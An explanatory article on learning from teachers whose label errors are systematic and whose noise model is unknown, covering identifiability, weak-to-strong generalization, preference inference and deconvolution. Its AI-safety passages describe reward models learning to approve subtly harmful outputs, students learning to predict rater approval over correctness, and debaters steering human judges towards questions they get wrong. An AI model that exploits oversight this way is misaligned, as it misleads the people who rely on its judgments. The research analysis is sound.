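# Learning from a teacher whose errors are systematic and whose noise model is unknown

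## What is a systematic teacher error, and what is a noise model?

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the animal they show, medical scans paired with a diagnosis, or chatbot answers marked correct or incorrect. The source of the labels, which may be a person, another model or a fixed rule, is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Teachers make mistakes, and researchers have studied the consequences for decades. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) traces the work back to a 1988 model in which yes-or-no labels flip at random.

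Systematic errors depend on the input or on the true answer in a regular way. They are harder to handle than random flips when nobody knows the rule behind them. Someone who knew the rule could often work backwards from the labels to the truth. Without it, the student needs other information, such as an assumption about the shape of the errors, a few labels known to be right, or whatever it had learned before training on the teacher's labels.

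### Notation and four kinds of noise

X is the input, Y is its true label and Y′ is the label the teacher gives. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) uses these letters for language models, where X is a query, Y a gold-standard answer and Y′ a smaller model's answer. The student is trained on pairs of X and Y′, but the quantity of interest is Y. The noise model, P(Y′ | Y, X), is the probability that the teacher gives the label Y′ to an input X whose true label is Y. The word "noise" is a little misleading, since a teacher who makes the same mistakes every time also has a noise model, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

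The simplest noise model is symmetric noise, in which the error rate δ is the same everywhere. With K possible labels, the teacher gives the true label with probability 1 − δ and each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability δ/(K − 1). For example, if a clerk sorts letters into five trays and picks a wrong tray at random 20% of the time, each letter has a 5% chance of landing in each of the four wrong trays.

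Error rates can also depend on the true class. Suppose a doctor misses 30% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. Two numbers no longer fit into one rate, so the usual device is a transition matrix T, with a row for each true label and a column for each label given:

| | Doctor reports a tumour | Doctor reports no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No tumour | 0.1 | 0.9 |

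In practice, a small tumour at the edge of the scan is easier to miss than a large one in the middle, so the error rate depends on the input as well as the class. Class-conditional noise ignores this difference because it uses a single matrix T for all inputs. Modelling the difference requires T(x), a separate matrix for each input x. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observed that most algorithms of its time did not address this case because it is so hard to model.

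In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) illustrate how input-dependent errors arise by damaging images and tables in controlled ways and having a pool of classifiers vote on the labels. As the contrast of a dog photograph falls, the fur and snout disappear but the silhouette remains, so "cat" becomes a plausible label. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from faulty labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when fallible raters produced errors at comparable rates. An overall error rate is therefore a poor description of a teacher.

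The labels may also be numbers, such as marks or quality scores. The standard noise model is then Y′ = Y + ε, where ε is an error with its own distribution. If an examiner is generous by 4 marks on average, give or take 2, an essay worth 60 receives between 62 and 66. Only the variation of up to 2 marks either way can change the essays' ranking. The average shift of 4 marks matters if there is a pass mark, because essays that should fail can then pass.

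### Why asking again does not help

Two raters mark chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. One is careless and mislabels one answer in five at random. If she labels each answer five times, with independent errors, and we take the majority label, the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. With fifteen labels, it falls to about 0.4%.

The other rater judges short answers perfectly but marks every long answer as correct. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are long, and half of those are wrong. He then mislabels 200 answers, which is again 20%. He mislabels the same 200 in each of the fifteen rounds. Repetition removes only errors that vary between rounds, so it doesn't remove his.

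Adding raters helps correct a preference for longer answers only if the new raters don't share it, and they may well share it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings from several projects that gathered human preferences, in which annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured a consistent but modest length bias. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, human annotators leaned towards the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when the gap was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. A correction that subtracted a fixed amount per word would therefore be wrong for either moderate or very large gaps. A longer answer is also sometimes better, so the rate at which raters choose longer answers is not their error rate.

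*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states the same contrast formally. It treats a human as a function that returns a random answer to each question. Taking enough samples overcomes the randomness, but if the human is systematically wrong about a question, the only remedy is to ask different questions. The post is about debate, a proposed safety scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Instead of a noise model, it assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. This is a much weaker assumption than knowing the noise model, but the bound holds only for a particular distribution of questions. Skilled debaters may steer the human towards an unusual set of questions, most of which the human gets wrong.

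### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Recovering the truth" can mean several things. A health service may only want the overall share of each true label, P(Y), such as the percentage of patients with a tumour. A forecaster wants the probability of each true label given the input, P(Y | X). A patient wants the true label for one scan.

Success at one goal is little evidence of success at the others. Suppose 500 of 1,000 essays deserve to pass, and a teacher fails 100 good ones and passes 100 bad ones. The teacher's pass rate is 50%, which is correct, but 200 essays are mislabelled.

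Label noise can distort the probabilities a student learns without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose the true answer to a certain type of question is "yes" with probability 0.6, and the teacher flips labels at random 20% of the time. The teacher then says "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is too low, but "yes" is still the better guess. Zhang and colleagues point out that symmetric noise does not move the decision boundary, the line at which the most likely label changes, as long as the teacher is more likely to give the true label than any other. Class-conditional noise can move it. If a teacher turns 30% of true "yes" answers into "no" and never errs the other way, it says "yes" with probability 0.42, and a student that picks the more common label will pick "no", even though "yes" is more likely to be true.

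Even perfect knowledge of P(Y | X) may not determine the correct answer for each item. If "yes" is right 60% of the time for inputs that look identical, the best possible guess is still wrong 40% of the time. Learning P(Y | X) and learning the correct answer for each item are the same goal only when the input determines the answer, as in arithmetic. Somerstep and colleagues aim to learn P(Y | X), whereas experiments on language models mostly report accuracy, so a theorem and an experiment on the same method may concern different goals.

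### Identifiable and consistent

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observations, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Identifiability is defined for unlimited data, so it does not depend on sample size.

Suppose the doctor's matrix above is known, and the doctor reports a tumour in 40% of patients. If p is the true share of patients with a tumour, then 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.40, which gives p = 0.5. No other share fits, so p is identifiable. If the doctor reported tumours at the same rate whether or not there was one, both rows of the matrix would be equal, every p would fit, and p would not be identifiable. Nor is p identifiable when the matrix is unknown, since a faultless doctor and a true share of 40% would produce the same reports. Identification is harder still when the error rate varies with the input x, because the matrix T(x) is unidentifiable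 in general. To address this, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar inputs have similar matrices.

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. Solving the equation above with the observed percentage of reports gives a consistent estimate of p. The raw percentage is not a consistent estimate because it converges to 40%, and a researcher who looked only at the shrinking error bars would grow more confident in a wrong number. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's labels has the same problem. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it approaches P(Y′ | X), which describes the teacher's own behaviour, including its errors.

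No method can be consistent for a quantity that is not identifiable, and even an identifiable quantity can require many reports to estimate accurately. Solving for p means dividing by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which enlarges any sampling error in the reports by two thirds. If a doctor reports tumours in 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the divisor is 0.1 and the sampling error grows tenfold.

### Students that already know something

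Older work on faulty labels mostly assumes a student that starts with no knowledge and learns about Y only through Y′. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has already learned from a vast amount of text and may be better at the task than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the labels then only need to elicit an ability the model already has, rather than teach it anything new.

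Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 30% wrong at random. A student that already understands reviews can notice that the labels fit "is this review favourable?" far better than "is this review long?", and can then classify the reviews more accurately than the teacher did. Now suppose the teacher is a rater who passes every long answer. His labels fit "is this answer correct?" fairly well, but they fit "would this rater approve?" perfectly. A capable student may have both concepts, and the labels favour learning to predict approval instead of correctness.

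Prior knowledge can replace a noise model only if we assume something about how that knowledge relates to the task. Somerstep and colleagues set two conditions for a genuine success. The estimate should converge to the truth when it uses both the pretrained model and the teacher's labels, but not when it uses only one of them. The second condition rules out trivial cases, in which the student needed no teacher or the teacher needed no correction.

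### Human oversight and the weak-to-strong test

Much of the recent interest in the problem comes from AI safety. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their output, and the raters may know less about the subject than the model does. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists reasons to expect systematic error in those judgments, such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. Its question is how to train a model towards good outputs when the raters cannot reliably recognise them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, raise the same worry about methods for helping people check models more capable than themselves.

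The errors can also affect the scoring of outputs the raters never saw. Developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings and score outputs in the raters' place. According to UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a reward model trained on flawed judgments can learn to approve outputs that are subtly incorrect, manipulative or harmful.

This problem is worst on what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding how far a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe is one such task, whereas spotting a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise. They argue that training for human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers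 are least likely to catch. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but the long-answer rater is a small example of the mechanism, since he rewards a model for writing at length.

Nobody can yet run the real experiment, with human teachers and a student far beyond them. Burns and colleagues therefore let a small model play the human. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, which makes it the teacher, and have it label fresh examples. A larger pretrained model trains on those labels. Finally they train another copy of the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

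PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the larger model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the teacher's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. In the original experiments, students usually beat their teachers, by amounts that varied a great deal with the task.

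PGR is sensitive to measurement error when the teacher and ceiling scores are close. If they are 78% and 80%, for example, a one-point error in measuring the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't show which errors the student has corrected. A student at 70% may have corrected some errors of every type, or it may have corrected all the careless slips and kept every mistake about long answers.

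The stand-in is realistic in one respect, because a small model's errors depend on the input, as human errors do. In other respects the test may be too easy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so may copy human errors more readily than today's students copy those of a small model. The test tasks may also have appeared in the pretraining text in some form, which would make the student's ability to do them easier to elicit. PGR also requires true labels, both for the ceiling and for the scoring, and the test has them because the researchers chose tasks with known answers.

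## Why can a teacher's labels alone not show where it is wrong?

A short calculation shows that when nobody has the true labels, even a close study of the labels a teacher gives cannot reveal the teacher's mistakes.

A teacher marks 60% of a large set of answers as correct. Let p be the share of answers that really are correct, m the fraction of correct answers the teacher rejects, and f the fraction of incorrect answers it accepts. Then

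p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = 0.60.

At least three explanations fit:

| True share correct (p) | Correct answers rejected (m) | Incorrect answers accepted (f) | Teacher's "yes" rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 20% |

Any true share p of correct answers is consistent with the teacher accepting 60% of them overall. If p is at least 60%, the labels fit a false-acceptance rate f = 0 and a false-rejection rate m = 1 − 0.6/p. If p is below 60%, they fit m = 0 and f = (0.6 − p)/(1 − p). The teacher could even be rejecting 40% of answers that are all correct, or accepting 60% of answers that are all wrong. The acceptance rate gives only one equation for the three unknowns p, m and f. Since all these explanations predict the same labels, collecting more labels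 cannot favour one over another.

The gap between knowns and unknowns widens as the number of possible labels grows. With K labels, the teacher's label frequencies supply K − 1 separate numbers, while the true shares and the transition matrix contain K² − 1 unknowns. For three labels, that is two numbers for eight unknowns. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) describe a teacher that assigns three labels with probabilities 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. One explanation that fits these frequencies has true probabilities of about 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23, and another has 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17. In both, the right label is the teacher's most common answer for every true class, so knowing this about the teacher would not show which explanation is correct.

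### When errors depend on the input

So far the calculation has used only the overall frequencies, but the student also sees which items received which label. That would help if the error rates were the same for every item. If they can vary from item to item, the number of unknowns grows faster than the information from the labels. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that with K classes, the student must estimate K² constants if errors depend only on the class, but K² functions if they depend on the input. For photographs, each function takes an input with roughly ten thousand to a million dimensions.

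The impossibility is easiest to see for a teacher that always gives the same answer to the same item, like the rater who passes every long answer. Let g(x) be the teacher's answer to item x, and let h(x) be any possible true labelling. If h is the truth, the teacher is wrong wherever g and h differ. Under the noise model "give the answer g(x) whatever the truth", the observed labels are certain for every choice of h. With ten yes-or-no items, all 1,024 possible true labellings fit perfectly, and they still do if the teacher labels the same items again. An eleventh item raises the number to 2,048.

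The teacher's labels alone cannot show where it is wrong, even if its answers are partly random. A noise model in which the teacher's label depends on the input but not on the true label, so that P(Y′ | Y, X) = P(Y′ | X), reproduces the teacher's behaviour exactly, whatever the true labels are. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar transition matrices. That assumption excludes errors that change abruptly between similar inputs, but it does not exclude the noise model above if the teacher's own answers vary smoothly with the input, so it is not enough on its own.

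An analyst could see from the labels that a rater approves every long answer. But the labels alone don't show how many of those answers are correct, so the analyst can't tell whether the rater is wrong to approve them all.

### The same problem for preferences

The difficulty also arises when inferring what people want from what they do. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that this behavior fits both a student who wanted to finish earlier but underestimated the work and one who wanted to finish even later but overestimated it.

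*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two hidden parts, a reward and a planner. The reward R scores each action in each situation. The planner p contains all the person's skill and biases. It turns a reward into a policy, which is a rule that fixes the person's action in every situation. An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. The policy corresponds to the teacher's labels, the reward to the truth, and the planner to the noise model.

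For any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. One such planner ignores its reward and always returns π, just as the noise model above ignored the true label. More observation cannot help, because the result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that the observer has no safe choice. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

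Scientists face many explanations for the same data all the time, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, in some reasonable programming language.
2. Any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy in one easy step, by applying p to R. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
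3. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that fits but is absurd. In one such pair, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they fulfil it perfectly. These pairs are close to the minimum in step 2.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is considerably more complex, because it must specify every human bias and its strength.

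A search for the simplest pair would then return an absurd one. The authors prove the third step for languages that can express the few operations involved, but they argue only informally for the fourth, which they call a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to include such details. They add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.

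One objection to the fourth step is that human behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest program that generates it might do so using the reasonable reward and planner. The absurd pairs, which are made from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The argument therefore needs the reasonable pair to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour, not just complex. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a reasonable pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation, whereas for the absurd pairs that shortfall is trivial. This seems to be extra information, which would add length, unless a short calculation could extract it from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence that none exists but not a proof.

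A separate part of their argument does not need the fourth step. It pairs the true reward, with its sign reversed, with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel and the behaviour is unchanged, but an observer who accepts this pair believes the person wants the opposite of what they actually want. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight. If the reversal takes three extra bits, the true pair is favoured by only 8 to 1. More data will never improve those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour, and measuring length in a different programming language could favour the reversed pair instead. In the labelling example, a true share of 40% and a teacher who is always wrong would also produce a "yes" rate of 60%.

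A poker hand in their appendix illustrates the reversal. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read her reasoning might be able to tell them apart, but would first have to know what each step meant.

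### Can modest assumptions settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of normative assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient for the inference. Normative assumptions are about what people are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. People must share such assumptions, because they routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree.

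Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a person who always minimized the negative of a reward would behave just like one who maximized the reward. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward on some of the tasks. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares, and had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned and inferred the rewards. The researchers then measured how much true reward an ideal planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

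With known rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, the method collected about 90% of the maximum on average. With no known rewards but a network that started out as a near-optimal planner, its two versions collected 85% and 86%. Without that starting point, they collected −4% and 3%.

One of the two methods that failed to recover the reward predicted behaviour better than those that succeeded. For an optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72% of moves on grids with new walls, while they predicted 62% to 64%. It also collected the same 2.6% for every type of demonstrator. This suggests that the network had learned to predict moves while ignoring the reward, much like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Likewise, a student's accuracy in predicting a teacher's labels is no evidence that it has found the truth.

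The experiment supports the claim that modest assumptions can be enough, at least in small artificial worlds where they roughly hold. But Shah and colleagues call the same-planner assumption strong, because people may have different biases on different tasks. A wrong assumption can also greatly reduce the reward collected. An exact planning model collected 98% of the reward when the demonstrator was optimal, but only 9% when the same demonstrator sometimes chose at random.

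### Bounds in place of an answer

If we can't justify assumptions strong enough to determine a single value, we may still be able to narrow the range, which statisticians call partial identification. Suppose that at most 10% of the labels are wrong for the earlier teacher, which says "yes" to 60% of items. Let a be the share of all items that are truly "yes" but labelled "no", and b the share that are truly "no" but labelled "yes". The true share of "yes" items is 0.6 + a − b. Since a + b is at most 0.1, the true share lies between 50% and 70%. Both ends are possible because all the errors may go in one direction.

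Different assumptions about the same teacher give different ranges:

| Assumption | Possible true share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| At most 10% of all labels are wrong | 50% to 70% |
| At most 10% of all labels are wrong, and every error is a missed "yes" | 60% to 70% |
| The teacher errs on at most 10% of the true "yes" items and at most 10% of the true "no" items | 56% to 67% |
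| The teacher misses exactly 30% of "yes" items and accepts exactly 10% of "no" items | 83% |

Solving the first equation for p gives p = (0.6 − f)/(1 − m − f), which produces the last two rows. The assumed teacher is worse in the final row, so that row lies outside every range above it except the first. A narrow range is therefore not evidence that the range is correct.

More labels do not shrink these ranges. Sampling error adds about 3 percentage points at each end with 1,000 labels and only a tenth of a point with a million, but the range from 50% to 70% remains. Even a range this wide may be enough for some decisions. If a school needs to know whether at least half of its essays deserve to pass, the answer is yes anywhere in the range.

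The same 10% limit on wrong labels allows much higher error rates in smaller groups, since all the wrong labels may fall in one group. If long answers make up 40% of the items, up to a quarter of their labels could be wrong, and if they make up 10%, all of them could be. Every individual label also remains in doubt, because the limit doesn't show which ones are wrong.

### Humans who are wrong on an unknown fraction of questions

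UK AISI's debate proposal, which puts a limit ε on the fraction of questions that human judges get wrong, applies the same idea to the conclusion of an argument. According to the discussion of the institute's research agenda, the aim is to find out whether errors on any set of questions within that limit could reverse the outcome of a debate, and to report uncertainty if they could.

In UK AISI's follow-up post from May 2025, Geoffrey Irving turns the idea into a rule. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human's answers to a set of questions he chooses, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often they arise. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under any replacement Bob is allowed to make.

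With 1,000 equally likely questions and ε at 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers. Alice loses if her case rests on a single human answer, because he can rewrite it, but she wins if any one of 25 separate human answers would prove her case, because at least 15 survive. The rule favours conclusions that many independent answers support, and it may not work at all for narrow questions. A comment on the post gives an extreme example, in which the judge can say whether any given computer program will ever stop running. The answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite them all.

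The proposal uses a limit on total error, which covers both systematic and random errors, so it doesn't need to separate them. A commenter on the agenda had asked what error would not be systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. For example, if a rater makes more mistakes late in the day, those mistakes may look random until the model includes the time.

It still requires a value for ε, which the labels do not supply. Wei Dai asked in the comments on Irving's post how anyone could check ε on questions that have no known answers. Irving suggested two options. For some questions, a team with more expertise and time could produce better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers would give a rough estimate of ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". It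 finds how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may have nothing to do with how often the judges are wrong. The first option is sounder, but it requires trusted labels in addition to the ordinary judge's.

The choice of questions matters as much as the judges' error rate ε, since debaters may steer towards questions that judges get wrong. If no question becomes more than k times as common as before, the error rate can rise to at most kε, which is 50% for ε = 1% and k = 50.

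### Information that can break the tie

Finding the teacher's errors requires something beyond its labels to rule out some of the possible explanations, most commonly limits on the noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that error rates depend only on the true class, and that the teacher gives each label more often to items of its own class than to items of any other. Both explanations in Nguyen and colleagues' three-label example meet the second condition, so it cannot rule out either one, and much depends on the first.

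If the teacher's error rates are the same in every group of items, comparing groups is informative. Say the teacher approves 10% of one group, which holds a sixth of the items, and 70% of the rest, for 60% overall. If it is more likely to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one, its approval rate in any group must lie between f, the rate at which it approves incorrect answers, and 1 − m, where m is the rate at which it rejects correct ones. So f is at most 10% and m at most 30%, which puts the true share of correct answers between 56% and 86%. A group known to contain only correct answers would give m exactly. But if the teacher's error rates differ between the two groups, as the long-answer rater's would, the calculation fails.

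Repeated or independent readings help when their errors are independent given the true label. Nguyen and colleagues put the minimum for a yes-or-no question at three labels per item. Two can be too few, as in the opening example, where two readings of the same item would agree 70% of the time under both the 80% and the 50% explanations. Three readings could distinguish the explanations, because all three would be "yes" for 34% of items under the first and 38% under the second.

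Pretrained knowledge can rule out most of the labellings that fit the teacher's answers if the student's concept of correctness is sound and training uses that concept.

Trusted labels can rule out some of the explanations. In the opening example, an expert could recheck a random sample of the items that the teacher marked "no". If the true share were 60% and the teacher made no errors, none of those labels would be wrong. Half would be wrong under the 80% explanation, and one in eight under the 50% explanation. A few dozen checks would usually be enough to tell these three apart, but many other explanations would remain. On the tasks where human judgment is least reliable, there may also be no expert to do the checking.

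## How does deconvolution work when the noise distribution is unknown?

Deconvolution recovers the distribution of a hidden quantity from observations that mix it with errors. Classical methods require a known noise model. Methods for unknown noise use much of the same arithmetic but have to get the noise model from another source.

### Inverting a known transition matrix

With a known transition matrix, the true share follows from the observed one, as it did for the doctor's reports. If a teacher says "yes" to 90% of the true "yes" items, 30% of the true "no" items and 60% of all items, the true share of "yes" items is

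p = (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

With more than two labels, the true shares form a row p, and multiplying it by the transition matrix T gives the row q of observed shares. Multiplying q by the inverse of T recovers p, if the inverse exists. For example, the clerk puts 20% of letters into wrong trays, 5% into each of the four. A tray that should hold a share s of the letters therefore receives 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.75s, so a tray that holds 35% of the letters should hold 40%.

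Statisticians call the two-label formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

The divisor is 0.6, as it was for the doctor, so sampling error again grows by two thirds. With 1,000 labels, the standard error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to about 2.6. More labels reduce this error, but they don't correct a mistake in the matrix. If the teacher actually says "yes" to 20% of the "no" items rather than 30%, the same 60% implies a true share of (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 57%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small divisors also cause problems for language-model judges.

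Some mistakes in the matrix lead to impossible answers. If the matrix says that the teacher answers "yes" to 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones, its overall "yes" rate must lie between 30% and 90%. A rate of 25% would imply a true share of −8%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it calls 5% of a larger set similar, the corrected share is about 2%. If it calls less than 3.2% similar, the formula gives a negative share, and the researchers set the estimate to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no defects, so the corrected share was zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. A wrong matrix can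 also give a share between 0% and 100%, and checking for impossible answers does not reveal the mistake in that case.

The matrix also has to stay the same from one batch to the next. It doesn't for the earlier rater who approves every long answer and judges short ones perfectly. If 40% of the answers are long, and half the answers of each length are correct, he approves every correct answer and 40% of the incorrect ones, for 70% overall. Inverting with those rates gives (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 50%, which is right. In a new batch where 80% of the answers are long, he approves 90%, and the same inversion gives 83%, although half the answers are still correct. So a matrix measured on one model's answers can give the wrong accuracy for a model that writes longer ones.

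### Numerical labels: recovery by division

If the error ε in a mark Y′ = Y + ε is independent of the true score Y, an examiner's errors follow the same pattern for good essays and bad ones. The mean and variance of the true scores can then be found by subtracting those of the errors from those of the marks. If the marks average 64 and the errors average 4, the true scores average 60. If the marks have a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 64, the true scores have a variance of 36.

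Recovering the whole distribution takes the characteristic function, φ_Y(t) = E[e^(itY)]. This is the average of cos(tY) + i sin(tY) over all the true scores, calculated at every frequency t. Low frequencies describe the broad shape of the distribution and high frequencies its fine detail, and together they determine it completely. For the teacher's marks,

φ_Y′(t) = E[e^(it(Y + ε))] = E[e^(itY) e^(itε)] = E[e^(itY)] E[e^(itε)] = φ_Y(t) φ_ε(t).

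The third equality uses independence. Adding an error to the score therefore multiplies the score's characteristic function by the error's, and division reverses this: φ_Y(t) = φ_Y′(t)/φ_ε(t), wherever φ_ε(t) is not zero. A standard formula then turns φ_Y back into a distribution.

The trouble is that, for errors with a smooth spread of values, the divisor shrinks towards zero as t grows. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks and there are 10,000 essays, so that the sampling error in φ_Y′ is about 0.01 at each frequency. The errors may follow a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

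| Width of detail | Frequency t | Divisor, normal errors | Sampling error after division | Divisor, Laplace errors | Sampling error after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 marks | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 6.3 marks | 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 3.1 marks | 2 | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A characteristic function never exceeds 1 in size, so an error of 30 is far larger than the function itself. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 900 million essays. *Deconvolution of distribution functions without integral transforms* (2025) notes that mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. The usual remedy is to ignore all frequencies above some cut-off, which limits the sampling error but also discards any real fine detail that those frequencies carry.

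### Why normal errors are the hard case

Fan (1988), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem*, showed that the best possible estimate improves more slowly with the number of labels n when the noise is smoother, meaning that its characteristic function shrinks faster. The published version, Fan (1991), *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, summarizes this as "the smoother, the harder". If the characteristic function falls like t^(−β), as it does for fairly rough noise, and the true density has k bounded derivatives, the error in the estimated density at a point falls like n^(−k/(2k + 2β + 1)). For normal noise, the error falls only like (log n)^(−k/2), a rate that Carroll and Hall had already found.

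For a density with two bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about 6 times as many labels without noise and about 23 times as many with Laplace noise (β = 2). With normal noise, halving the error requires squaring the number of labels, so a researcher with 1,000 would need a million, and then a million million to halve it again. The share of essays below a pass mark is somewhat easier to estimate than the density, but with normal noise its error also falls only as a negative power of log n.

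These rates describe the worst case among all densities of the given smoothness. *Rates of convergence for nonparametric deconvolution* obtains better rates when the true density is very smooth. The average true score is no harder to estimate than it would be without noise. Convergence is slower when the teacher gives several scores per item and we want their joint distribution. For d scores, *Adaptive minimax multivariate L¹-deconvolution* (2026) derives an optimal rate of n^(−1/(2 + d)) when the noise is fairly rough (β = 1) and no further smoothness is assumed of the true distribution. Halving the error then takes 8 times as many labels for one score and 128 times as many for five.

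All this assumes that the researcher has the right noise distribution. If the researcher assumes normal errors that are slightly too wide, the division leaves a factor that grows without limit at high frequencies. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020) cites a 2004 result by Meister that a misspecified noise distribution can make the expected squared error grow to infinity. Recent methods still often assume that the noise distribution is known, as *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference* (2026) does.

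### Replacing the noise model with a second reading

A sample of pure noise can substitute for a known noise distribution, and *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution* (2007) assumes such a sample is available. An examiner could supply one by marking essays whose true scores are already known, but that requires trusted labels. Another substitute is a second reading of each essay, which doesn't require trusted labels.

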